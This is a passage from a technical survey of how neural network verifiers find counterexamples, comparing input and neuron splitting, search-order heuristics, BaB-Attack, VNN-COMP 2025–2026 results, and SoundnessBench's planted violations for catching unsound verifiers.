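| Eight variables | CEGIS | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Eight variables | CT-BaB | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

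This is the closest available comparison between searching in subregions and searching the whole box, but CT-BaB also differs from CEGIS in that it trains on bounds and uses a different method to enlarge the region of attraction. A fairer test would keep the bounds and move only the gradient search to the whole box. The results also measure how easy the finished controllers are to verify, not how soon either search found a counterexample.

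Part of the time saved comes from CT-BaB passing its final set of subregions to α,β-CROWN, which then does not have to start from the full box. Without those subregions, the proof for six variables took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the proof for eight variables was still unfinished after 12 hours.

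## Image classifiers: splitting on neurons instead of inputs

A drone's state has six or eight variables, but even a small image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, too many to split one by one. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on whether neurons are on or off. They still cannot check every subproblem, so whether they find a counterexample in time can depend on the search order. In 2022, a search of this kind found 88 violations that strong attacks on the whole region had missed, but those attacks had already found 13,430 on the same networks.

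### Cutting where a neuron switches

Activation splitting picks a neuron that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and creates one subproblem for each state. In each subproblem, the neuron's ReLU is linear, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it and the bounds usually tighten.

Each choice also restricts the inputs to a smaller set. The boundary where a neuron switches usually runs at an angle to the sides of the box, which is why DCut makes angled cuts. Splitting on a neuron therefore usually produces pieces that are not boxes and have no obvious midpoint to test.

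The XOR network from the section on Charon shows the difference. Its inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and its only undecided neuron switches along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. Splitting on that neuron cuts the square into two triangles. The smallest box around either triangle is the whole square, so testing the center of that box would give (0.5, 0.5) both times, where the margin is highest. But the network is linear on each triangle, so a linear program can find the worst points, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). The margin at both is 0.2, which proves the property after one split. If the property required a margin of at least 0.25, either corner would be a counterexample.

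While other neurons remain undecided, the linear program finds the worst point only for a simplified network. Bunel and colleagues run the real network on that point or on random points. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* tests the input at which its computed lower bound is reached. In the real network, the neuron chosen for the split may have the opposite state at such a point, so the point belongs to a different piece. Any input in the original box that violates the property is still a counterexample, whichever piece it belongs to.

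The search ends at the latest when the verifier has fixed every neuron, which can take an exponential number of subproblems.

### When each kind of split works better

Bunel and colleagues prefer input splitting for small networks with few inputs. It is simple because the verifier only changes one input's limits and never creates a subproblem that no input satisfies. Narrower input ranges can also tighten the ranges of neurons in every layer, whereas splitting on a neuron may not tighten the ranges in earlier layers.

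They prefer activation splitting for large networks with many inputs, because trying a cut along every input is slow and the inputs are only a small fraction of the possible places to split. They also recommend it for small networks where neurons in the same layer respond to similar combinations of inputs, because fixing one neuron then narrows the ranges of the others.

The number of inputs does not alone determine whether splitting on inputs or on neurons works better. On ACAS Xu, the best input-splitting method tested solved 98.4% of 188 problems within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits on neurons, solved 79.3% in two hours. Most of that gap came from better bounds and better choices of split. With simple splitting rules and equally tight bounds, the two approaches did about equally well.

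On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, the same input-splitting method did much worse than a general-purpose optimiser. Most methods that split on neurons did worse still, and Reluplex, Neurify and two others solved none of the easy problems within 100 seconds. One of the four recalculated every neuron's range with linear programs, which took too long. BaBSR, which succeeded, uses looser bounds and quickly estimates how much fixing each neuron would improve the result. These comparisons combine proofs with counterexamples, and the problems with similar neurons contained no violations, so the advice to split on neurons applies mainly to proofs.

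### The next subproblem

A verifier that takes subproblems in the order it created them gets through about nine levels of splitting in 1,000 subproblems, unless it certifies many along the way. By then it has fixed about nine neurons out of hundreds or thousands in each subproblem, and most of the approximation error may remain.

Bunel and colleagues instead take the subproblem with the lowest bound first. This suits a proof, because the lowest of these bounds is the bound for the whole region. But splitting usually raises the bound, so this order tends to return to subproblems with few fixed neurons. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured how splitting changes the bound in α,β-CROWN. On three networks that classify CIFAR-10 colour photographs, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths from the original problem to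 its final subproblems. On a four-layer digit classifier, it never fell along 72% of them.

The paper's tool, BMiner, uses this regularity to skip levels. It fixes several neurons at once to find the depth at which a path becomes certified, which cut the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems. Skipping levels mainly helps with proofs, because a path that leads to a counterexample never becomes certified.

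### Oliva's score

The verifier Oliva, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tries to visit the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample first. It gives each undecided subproblem the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of neurons fixed so far, K is the total number of neurons, p is the lower bound on the margin, and p_min is the lowest such bound. Both bounds are negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The default value of λ is 0.5.

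A very negative bound suggests that the network may come close to a violation. Greater depth also raises a subproblem's priority because the verifier approximates fewer neurons there, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real violation.

The depth term has almost no effect. On a network with 6,244 neurons, ten more levels raise depth/K by only 0.0016, so a difference of 0.16% of p_min between two subproblems' bounds cancels them out. With the default setting, Oliva therefore nearly always picks the subproblem with the lowest bound, as Bunel and colleagues did in 2020.

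An experiment on 25 problems with this network supports the same conclusion. Oliva was on average 3.39 to 4.69 times as fast as a search in order of creation, for values of λ from 0 to 1. Setting λ to 0 removes depth from the score and leaves the lowest-bound-first order from 2020, so including depth made the search at most 38% faster. Most of Oliva's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with a baseline that ignores the bounds.

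Oliva has two variants. The greedy one always splits the subproblem with the highest score. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts many poor choices at first and gradually fewer. This variant starts at the original problem and moves down the tree of subproblems, choosing between two branches at each split. If their best scores differ by Δ, it chooses the less promising branch with probability ½ · exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% with each step. For a difference of 0.1, this probability is about 45% at first, 24% after 200 steps and practically zero after 500.

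Each step adds two subproblems, so an annealing search that ends within a few hundred subproblems makes many of its choices almost at random. The annealing variant was still about as fast as the greedy one. When Oliva's developers varied the cooling rate, the slowest cooling, which keeps the choices random for longest, gave the best average. The score may therefore matter less than the greedy results suggest, but measuring how much it matters would require a run in purely random order.

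### ABONN's search by trial

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, had already used the same score in a tool called ABONN. ABONN searches by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries a branch, records how promising it looks, and uses the record to choose the next one. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

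score + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of subproblems explored from the fork down and n is the number in that branch. The second term favours neglected branches. Suppose one branch has a score of 0.6 and 17 subproblems, and the other has a score of 0.5 and only three. Their values are then 0.72 and 0.78, so ABONN explores the second branch despite its lower score.

On 552 problems with five image classifiers, ABONN solved 397, compared with 230 for a search in order of creation and 249 for α,β-CROWN. ABONN's gain over the search in order of creation came entirely from the CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved 248 problems and the other search solved 76. On the digit networks, ABONN solved slightly fewer, 149 compared with 154.

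Fukuda and colleagues reported results for violations and proofs separately on two of the networks. On a digit network, ABONN took about as long as the baseline for proofs and did better on violations. On a CIFAR-10 network it was faster at both, although changing the order should not shorten a proof. They suspect that the new order also led to better choices of which neuron to split, so better targeting of counterexamples may not explain the whole gain.

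Oliva's annealing variant found counterexamples for some difficult problems on which ABONN ran out of time. However, the variant ran several times with different random seeds, while ABONN, which is deterministic, ran once. In one case, ABONN still found no counterexample after running past the 1,000-second limit.

### Typical speedups and record speedups

Oliva's developers tested it on 690 problems with five networks, allowing 1,000 seconds for each problem. Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as the baseline on the MNIST digit networks and up to 80 times as fast on the CIFAR-10 networks. The baseline uses the same bounds and chooses neurons the same way, but takes subproblems in the order they were created. The table shows the number of problems each tool solved and the greedy variant's speedup over the baseline.

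| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Median speedup | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 1.04 | 0.11–22 |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 1.10 | 0.02–6 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 6.93 | 1.07–81 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 2.80 | 1.01–54 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 2.95 | 0.81–68 |
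| All | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 2.21 | 0.02–81 |

The largest speedups are far from typical. The median speedup is 2.2 overall and close to 1 on the digit networks, where Oliva usually made no difference. On one digit problem, Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues' argument that a new order does no harm holds only for proofs, because it relies on the verifier visiting the same subproblems in the end.

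For violated problems alone, the greedy variant's median speedup was about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. For proofs, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time. On the base network, the overall median of 6.93 is higher than the median for either group because the two groups don't cover every problem. The violated group includes only problems in which the baseline also found a counterexample, so it leaves out those on which the baseline ran out of time, where the speedups were largest. The highest speedup was 81, on a problem that Oliva finished in about 12 seconds while the baseline was still searching at 1,000 seconds, so the true ratio could be higher.

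The number of problems solved is therefore better evidence than the speedups. The greedy variant solved 271 problems that the baseline did not, and missed eight that the baseline solved. Since the order hardly affects proofs, the greedy variant probably solved most of the 271 by finding violations.

Many of them may also be violations that a gradient attack would have found at once. To avoid trivial problems, Oliva's developers adjusted how far each pixel could change until the baseline needed more than one subproblem. This removes violations found by the verifier's first test point, but not those that a longer gradient search would find. Oliva's algorithm doesn't start with a gradient attack, and VeriNet's results on digit classifiers suggest that one could have solved many of these problems.

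The comparison with NeuralSAT only partly answers this objection. NeuralSAT began with a random attack, yet the greedy variant solved 226 problems that NeuralSAT did not and missed 30 that NeuralSAT solved. But random searches without gradients, such as FFN's, work poorly with thousands of inputs. All the tools also ran on an eight-core CPU, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it relies on a GPU to bound many subproblems at once.

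### What remains after strong attacks

A fairer test runs the gradient attacks first and searches only the problems they leave. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. It ran two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. α,β-CROWN then tried to prove the property for the remaining images. This left 3,200 undecided images across six of the networks and one across the other two, which had been trained to be easy to verify.

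BaB-Attack fixes eight neurons at a time, which splits each subproblem it expands into up to 256 new ones. It computes all their bounds on a graphics processor and discards the certified ones. It then randomly samples a limited number of the rest, slightly favouring low bounds, and repeats the process eight levels deeper. An optimiser searches the most promising subproblems for a counterexample. Because BaB-Attack drops subproblems it has not certified, it can miss violations and cannot prove a property. But it quickly reaches subproblems with many fixed neurons, which a search that expands the lowest bound first rarely does.

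BaB-Attack also keeps a pool of inputs that almost violate the property, starting with ones found by PGD. If a neuron has the same state for every input in the pool, BaB-Attack can fix it in that state to make the optimiser's problem smaller. It also searches around individual inputs in the pool by freeing the neurons whose states differ across the pool and keeping the others fixed. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had earlier searched a network's linear pieces directly. Its attack improved on the Carlini-Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

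The table compares BaB-Attack with an optimiser that searches the whole problem. Both had up to an hour per image.

| Network | Found by the first attacks | Left undecided | Found by the optimiser | Found by BaB-Attack | Average time of BaB-Attack's successes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 55 |
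| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 108 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 66 |
| Total | 13,430 | 3,200 | 56 | 88 | 99 |

These 88 violations are good evidence that searching over neuron states can find counterexamples that gradient attacks miss, since each PGD version had already taken at least half a million steps per image. But they make up only about one in 150 of all the violations that the first attacks and BaB-Attack found. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,112 undecided images have a counterexample.

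The 99-second average excludes the failed searches. If every failure used the full hour, BaB-Attack spent about 35 hours for each violation it found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend it only for cases that faster attacks cannot solve, and they say in their conference slides that it is now part of α,β-CROWN.

A search over the whole region could still find some of the missed violations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran six more attacks on the undecided images. The most successful, a random search called Square, found seven violations on the two networks that classify digits. Square took about 8 to 12 seconds per image.

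They also measured what each part of BaB-Attack contributes on the digit networks. On network A, choosing subproblems by their bounds instead of at random raised the number of violations found from 8 to 16. Adding searches around near misses, where earlier attempts (including PGD over the whole region) had almost succeeded, raised it to 20. On network B, the same two changes raised the number from 4 to 6 and then to 31, so most of the violations there came from searching around near misses.

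## Verification competitions of 2025 and 2026: easy violations and hidden ones

BaB-Attack's developers chose the networks on which it found its 88 extra violations. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a broader test, because each year it runs many verifiers on the same problems. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant that runs a gradient attack on the whole region and never splits it, found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. More than half of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved no problems. Another quarter comes from SoundnessBench, whose networks hide planted violations from gradient attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 of those violations, and SuperSimple found none.

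### The rules

In both years, a tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for running out of time. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

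According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers dropped the bonus for speed that year. The scores therefore don't reflect how quickly a tool found a violation, but Ladner and colleagues list every tool's running time on every 2026 problem, with start-up time subtracted.

The stricter checks of 2026 closed a loophole that had allowed two tools to reach opposite verdicts and both count as correct. In earlier years, a small tolerance applied to the whole property, including the input limits, so one tool could prove the exact property while another submitted a counterexample to the slightly relaxed version.

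Invalid counterexamples can greatly reduce a verifier's score. On the safenlp benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones, which reduced its score there to zero. If it had left those 86 unanswered, it would have narrowly taken third place overall instead of fourth. A bug in Agate, a new entrant, corrupted its counterexamples and caused many of its 955 wrong answers.

The organisers cannot check proofs in the same way, so they count a claimed proof as wrong only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox has no proof method, but it reports that a property holds if the lowest and highest outputs it has found are within the limits. The organisers credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, they credited ACT with proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool had 123. No tool found a counterexample there,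 and the benchmark's developers had already removed most of the problems where PGD could find a violation.

ACT's claims may be correct, but the competition can't determine whether they are. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the verifier Marabou also claimed to prove every property on a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and its results later turned out to be unsound. They built a benchmark with known violations because the competition can't check such claims.

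α,β-CROWN won in both years. NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA followed in 2025, and Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT in 2026. Vibecheck's developers, who also maintain nnenum, created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

### Which tools attack first

The entrants differ in what they try before a proof, and in whether they look for counterexamples again once they have split the problem.

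| Tool | First step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | PGD on the whole region | branch and bound on inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | randomised attack, then a gradient attack | search over neuron states |
| NNV | a fixed number of simulations | increasingly exact output sets |
| SuperSimple | PGD on the whole region | bounds on the whole region, no splitting |
| SobolBox | evenly spread samples | optimisation from the best samples, no splitting |
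| CORA | bounds, with a test point computed from them | the same in each subregion, splitting inputs and neurons |
| ACT | not specified | branch and bound, with random testing (fuzzing) |
| PyRAT | not specified | branch and bound on inputs for small networks, on neurons for larger ones |
| Vibecheck | not specified | bounds, an exact optimiser, and branch and bound on a graphics processor |

α,β-CROWN can also look for counterexamples after splitting, since it now includes BaB-Attack. ACT's search draws on Oliva, ABONN and BMiner, so it is the entrant closest to the research on search order. SobolBox takes its samples from a Sobol sequence, which covers the region evenly however many points it draws. Even spacing alone can at most halve the average number of tests, so SobolBox relies on the optimisation that follows.

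NeuralSAT has the most explicit order of steps. It starts with the shrinking-box search that FFN uses, then tries a gradient attack, and begins its own search only if neither finds a counterexample. The first prototype lacked these quick checks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes NeuralSAT's own search, which is adapted from solvers for logic problems. The search assumes a state for a neuron, either on or off, computes bounds, and records a rule whenever an assumption rules out a violation.

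In one example, a violation requires a positive output. When NeuralSAT assumes that one of the two hidden neurons is off, the upper bound on the output falls to −1, so it records that the neuron must be on in any violation and never checks the off case again. In a larger network, one such rule can eliminate many subproblems. NeuralSAT also restarts from time to time, keeping its rules but making its choices in a new order. On one difficult benchmark, the learned rules and restarts together raised the number of solved problems by 53%.

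### Violations found in 2026

The table shows how many violations each tool found on six benchmarks, with its totals for the 24 benchmarks of the main track. A dash means the tool did not enter or solved nothing.

| Tool | ACAS Xu | lsnc_relu | safenlp | cora | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | All violations | All proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 47 | 12 | 662 | 127 | 33 | 38 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
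| Vibecheck | 47 | 12 | 662 | 127 | 33 | 39 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 47 | 8 | 660 | 126 | 31 | 35 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| SuperSimple | 38 | – | 662 | 126 | 33 | 35 | 1,007 | 544 |
| NeuralSAT | 44 | – | 573 | 127 | 33 | 36 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 47 | 9 | 645 | 104 | 12 | 10 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 47 | – | 639 | 119 | – | – | 898 | 878 |
| ACT | 46 | – | 585 | 4 | 14 | – | 759 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 42 | – | 203 | – | – | – | 355 | 204 |

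SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but completed only 27% as many proofs. Splitting therefore matters far more for completing proofs than for finding counterexamples on these benchmarks.

On ACAS Xu, methods that search the whole region did well. NNV found all 47 violations in 7 to 8 seconds each, while its proofs took at least 17 seconds, so it almost certainly found every violation in its opening simulations. α,β-CROWN took at most about half a second per violation. Its proofs took either about 0.3 seconds, when one bound was probably enough, or at least 1.4 seconds. This suggests that it too found the violations before it started splitting.

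CORA, which tests points inside subregions, also found all 47, but it was slower than α,β-CROWN every time. It took at most 44.5 seconds, on property 2 for network 5_3. The two programs differ in other ways, so the times do not isolate the effect of the search method, but they are no evidence that splitting finds these violations sooner.

NeuralSAT found 42 of its 44 violations in under 1.5 seconds, probably with its opening attacks. The other two, violations of property 2 on networks 1_2 and 1_3, took about 17 seconds, longer than its quickest proofs, and may have come from the search itself. SuperSimple missed nine violations, including ones on networks 1_3, 1_5, 1_6 and 3_2, where violations are rare and FFN also had trouble.

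The 2026 results also correct the count by Das and colleagues, who reported that property 2 fails on 43 networks. Several tools have now proved the property on six of the 45 networks, which leaves 39. The six include 1_1, 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9, so FFN's poor results on those four do not show that it missed rare violations.

On networks with many inputs, gradients did better than sampling. SuperSimple found all 33 known violations on CIFAR-100 and 35 of 39 on TinyImageNet, while NNV found 12 and 10 respectively. On ACAS Xu, sampling did better. These results support running both kinds of attack before attempting a proof, as NeuralSAT does.

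CORA's test points had easily beaten a one-step gradient attack on safenlp. In 2026, however, SuperSimple's longer attack found all 662 violations there without splitting anything, typically in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds each, while CORA found 639. CORA's earlier advantage therefore came from the weakness of the one-step attack.

ACT's results do not show that search order helps either. It found only four of the 127 violations on the cora benchmark, whereas SuperSimple's single attack found 126. A weakness elsewhere in ACT could explain this, since the competition did not test its search order separately. Technical faults also affect other totals. CORA found no violations on collins-rul-cnn and metaroom, although it had found violations on both in Koller and colleagues' experiments.

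### What the attacks left for splitting

SuperSimple solved at least one problem on 13 benchmarks that contain violations, not counting SoundnessBench. The best tool's results on each of these benchmarks add up to 1,043 violations, and SuperSimple found 97% of that total. Without safenlp, which has most of the violations, the figure is 91%.

Of the 36 violations that SuperSimple missed, 25 were on ACAS Xu and sat_relu, a set of logic puzzles encoded as networks. NNV found every known violation on both. Using the better of the two tools on each benchmark would miss only eight violations, less than 1% of the total. If NNV found all its violations through simulation, at most those eight needed splitting.

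The way developers build benchmarks can make attacks look better than they are. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's developers used an attack to identify violated properties and kept some to catch unsound verifiers, so it is unsurprising that another attack finds them. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the benchmark's 200 problems undecided. Every other tool that attempted the problems left at least those 40 undecided, and nobody knows whether any of them contain a violation.

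The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf has the opposite bias, because its developers adjusted the problems until a simple PGD attack no longer found violations easily. As a result, SuperSimple found none, but α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six. NNV and SobolBox each found three, so at least half of these violations probably did not require splitting, though the other three may have.

NNV found nine of the 12 violations in the drone-stability benchmark lsnc_relu, where SuperSimple solved nothing. The other 68 properties hold, so the 12 problems that auto_LiRPA solved in Singh and colleagues' experiment were exactly the violated ones.

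Gradients are also of little use on the traffic-sign benchmark because its networks replace many internal values with +1 or −1. A small change to the input usually leaves these values unchanged, so the gradient is zero. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations there, Vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one, and SuperSimple solved nothing. No tool proved any property on the benchmark. If the bounds were too loose to certify anything, discarding safe pieces of the input region cannot explain the 36 violations. A specialised attack is at least as likely an explanation as splitting.

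### How SoundnessBench hides a violation

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks that each contain deliberate violations. The networks have 10, 25 or 75 inputs and include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The training data are random points with random labels. Each point has a box around it in which every input can change by up to ε (0.2 or 0.5). The property requires the network to give the point's label throughout the box.

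For each network, ten boxes were chosen and one violating input was planted near a corner of each. Every coordinate of that input was between 98% and 100% of ε away from its central value. The network was then trained toward two conflicting goals.

The first goal is to make the network misclassify the planted input x*. If y is the right class and w the wrong one, the loss for x* is

max(0, f_y(x*) − f_w(x*) + 0.01).

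This loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training does not push the lead any further. A larger lead would create a slope that a gradient attack could follow. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on four versions of one convolutional network. On average, 5.8 to 10 of the ten violations stayed hidden with this cap on the loss, compared with at most 1.2 with an ordinary uncapped loss.

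The second goal is to make the network correctly classify every input that an attack tries. In each round of training, PGD searches every box for misclassified inputs, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Correcting one input can make the network misclassify another that it had already learned, so the training also reuses the attack results from the previous 300 rounds. When Zhou and colleagues reused results from only ten rounds or fewer, no violation stayed hidden.

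They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted violations. Another 260 boxes have no planted violation, so a tool cannot simply report every property as false.

Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from the planted inputs to the nearest input that the network classifies correctly. On a network with 25 inputs and boxes of width 1, this distance averaged 0.00026. A cube that extends this far around a planted input fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The violating area may stretch further in some directions, but random sampling has practically no chance of hitting a target this small.

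Splitting would not make midpoint tests practical either. To guarantee that a midpoint lands in such a cube, a verifier would have to halve the range of each of the 25 inputs 11 times. That takes 275 cuts even if it chooses the correct half every time, and without good bounds there could be 2²⁷⁵ boxes to check. Computing test points, as CORA does, requires less splitting because this method can find the worst input in a piece once no neuron there is undecided.

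Unlike natural violations, the planted ones are tiny and all lie near corners, so someone who knew the design could start a search from each corner. With ten inputs there are only 1,024 corners, about as many as the 1,000 random starts that Zhou and colleagues used. This shortcut quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since 25 inputs give 33 million corners.

### Bugs that discard the violation

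Discarding certified pieces is safe only if the bounds are correct. SoundnessBench exposed errors in three verifiers that reported properties as proven despite known counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its mean. Both rely on the library auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. When that was false, auto_LiRPA returned wrong bounds without any warning. On one network with nine hidden violations, both tools "proved" all nine properties when they split on neurons. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

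The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that it had proved all ten violated properties on one network with smooth tanh neurons and 19 of 20 on the two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with a commercial optimiser, but the cause is still unknown.

A bug of this kind can make splitting worse than testing the whole region. Once a verifier wrongly certifies the piece that contains a violation, it will never test that piece again, however much time it has. An attack on the whole region does not use the bounds, so it could still find the violation. Running an attack first also gives some protection against errors in the proof.

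Such errors can easily go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT drop a random share β of the new subproblems in each round. Neither tool gave a false proof when β was below 0.38. This is because each split leaves 2(1 − β) subproblems on average, so when β is below one half, their number keeps growing unless bounds certify enough of them. A verifier that has lost the only subproblem with a violation will therefore usually time out rather than give a detectably wrong answer.

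### Who found the hidden violations

In the original experiment, the 2024 versions of the verifiers had 100 seconds per problem. Zhou and colleagues give percentages averaged over several networks, and readers can use these to work out the number of violations found.

| Networks | Hidden violations | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
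| Convolutional, ReLU | 106 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 20 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fully connected | 31 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

No version found more than 5% of the hidden violations, and PyRAT found none. Many of the successes probably came from the attack rather than the splitting. When Zhou and colleagues repeated an average-pooling experiment with different random seeds, α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the violations. They attribute the variation to the random starting points of its PGD attack. Another attack could therefore still find some violations that 1,000 restarts had missed.

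The sigmoid networks, whose neurons use a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, provide better evidence that splitting the input region helps find violations. On these networks, α,β-CROWN found four violations and NeuralSAT found two when they split on inputs, but neither found any when splitting on neurons. If the opening attack was the same in both settings, the input splitting must explain the difference. But these counts are small, and Marabou found one or two violations on the same networks without input splitting.

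The unplanted problems give a clearer comparison of how well the two kinds of split work for proofs. On the fully connected networks, which have ten inputs, α,β-CROWN proved 70% of these properties by splitting on inputs and 50% by splitting on neurons. On the ordinary convolutional networks, which have 25 or 75 inputs, splitting on neurons proved slightly more, 32% compared with 28%.

The 2026 competition used a different version of SoundnessBench, with 60 problems on two networks. Ladner and colleagues list about 12,000 inputs for this version, compared with 75 in the original. Each tool had about 150 seconds per problem.

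| Tool | Violations found | Proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

(n2v is a Python successor to NNV that includes a PGD attack. α,β-CROWN's one wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck on this benchmark, by 440 points to 530.)

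If the 14 proofs are correct, at most 46 of the properties are violated, and α,β-CROWN found nearly all of them. SuperSimple's failure confirms that ordinary PGD has difficulty finding these violations. This is the competition's strongest result for tools that do more than attack the whole region. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped it prepare, but Vibecheck comes from another university and did almost as well.

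Splitting alone does not explain the result, because CORA tests a computed point in every subproblem but found none of the violations. PyRAT, which also uses branch and bound, found seven. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck combine branch and bound with exact optimisers and other methods, and Ladner and colleagues do not report which of these found the counterexamples. Running α,β-CROWN once without its attacks and once with only its attacks would show how many of the 45 came from searching inside subproblems.
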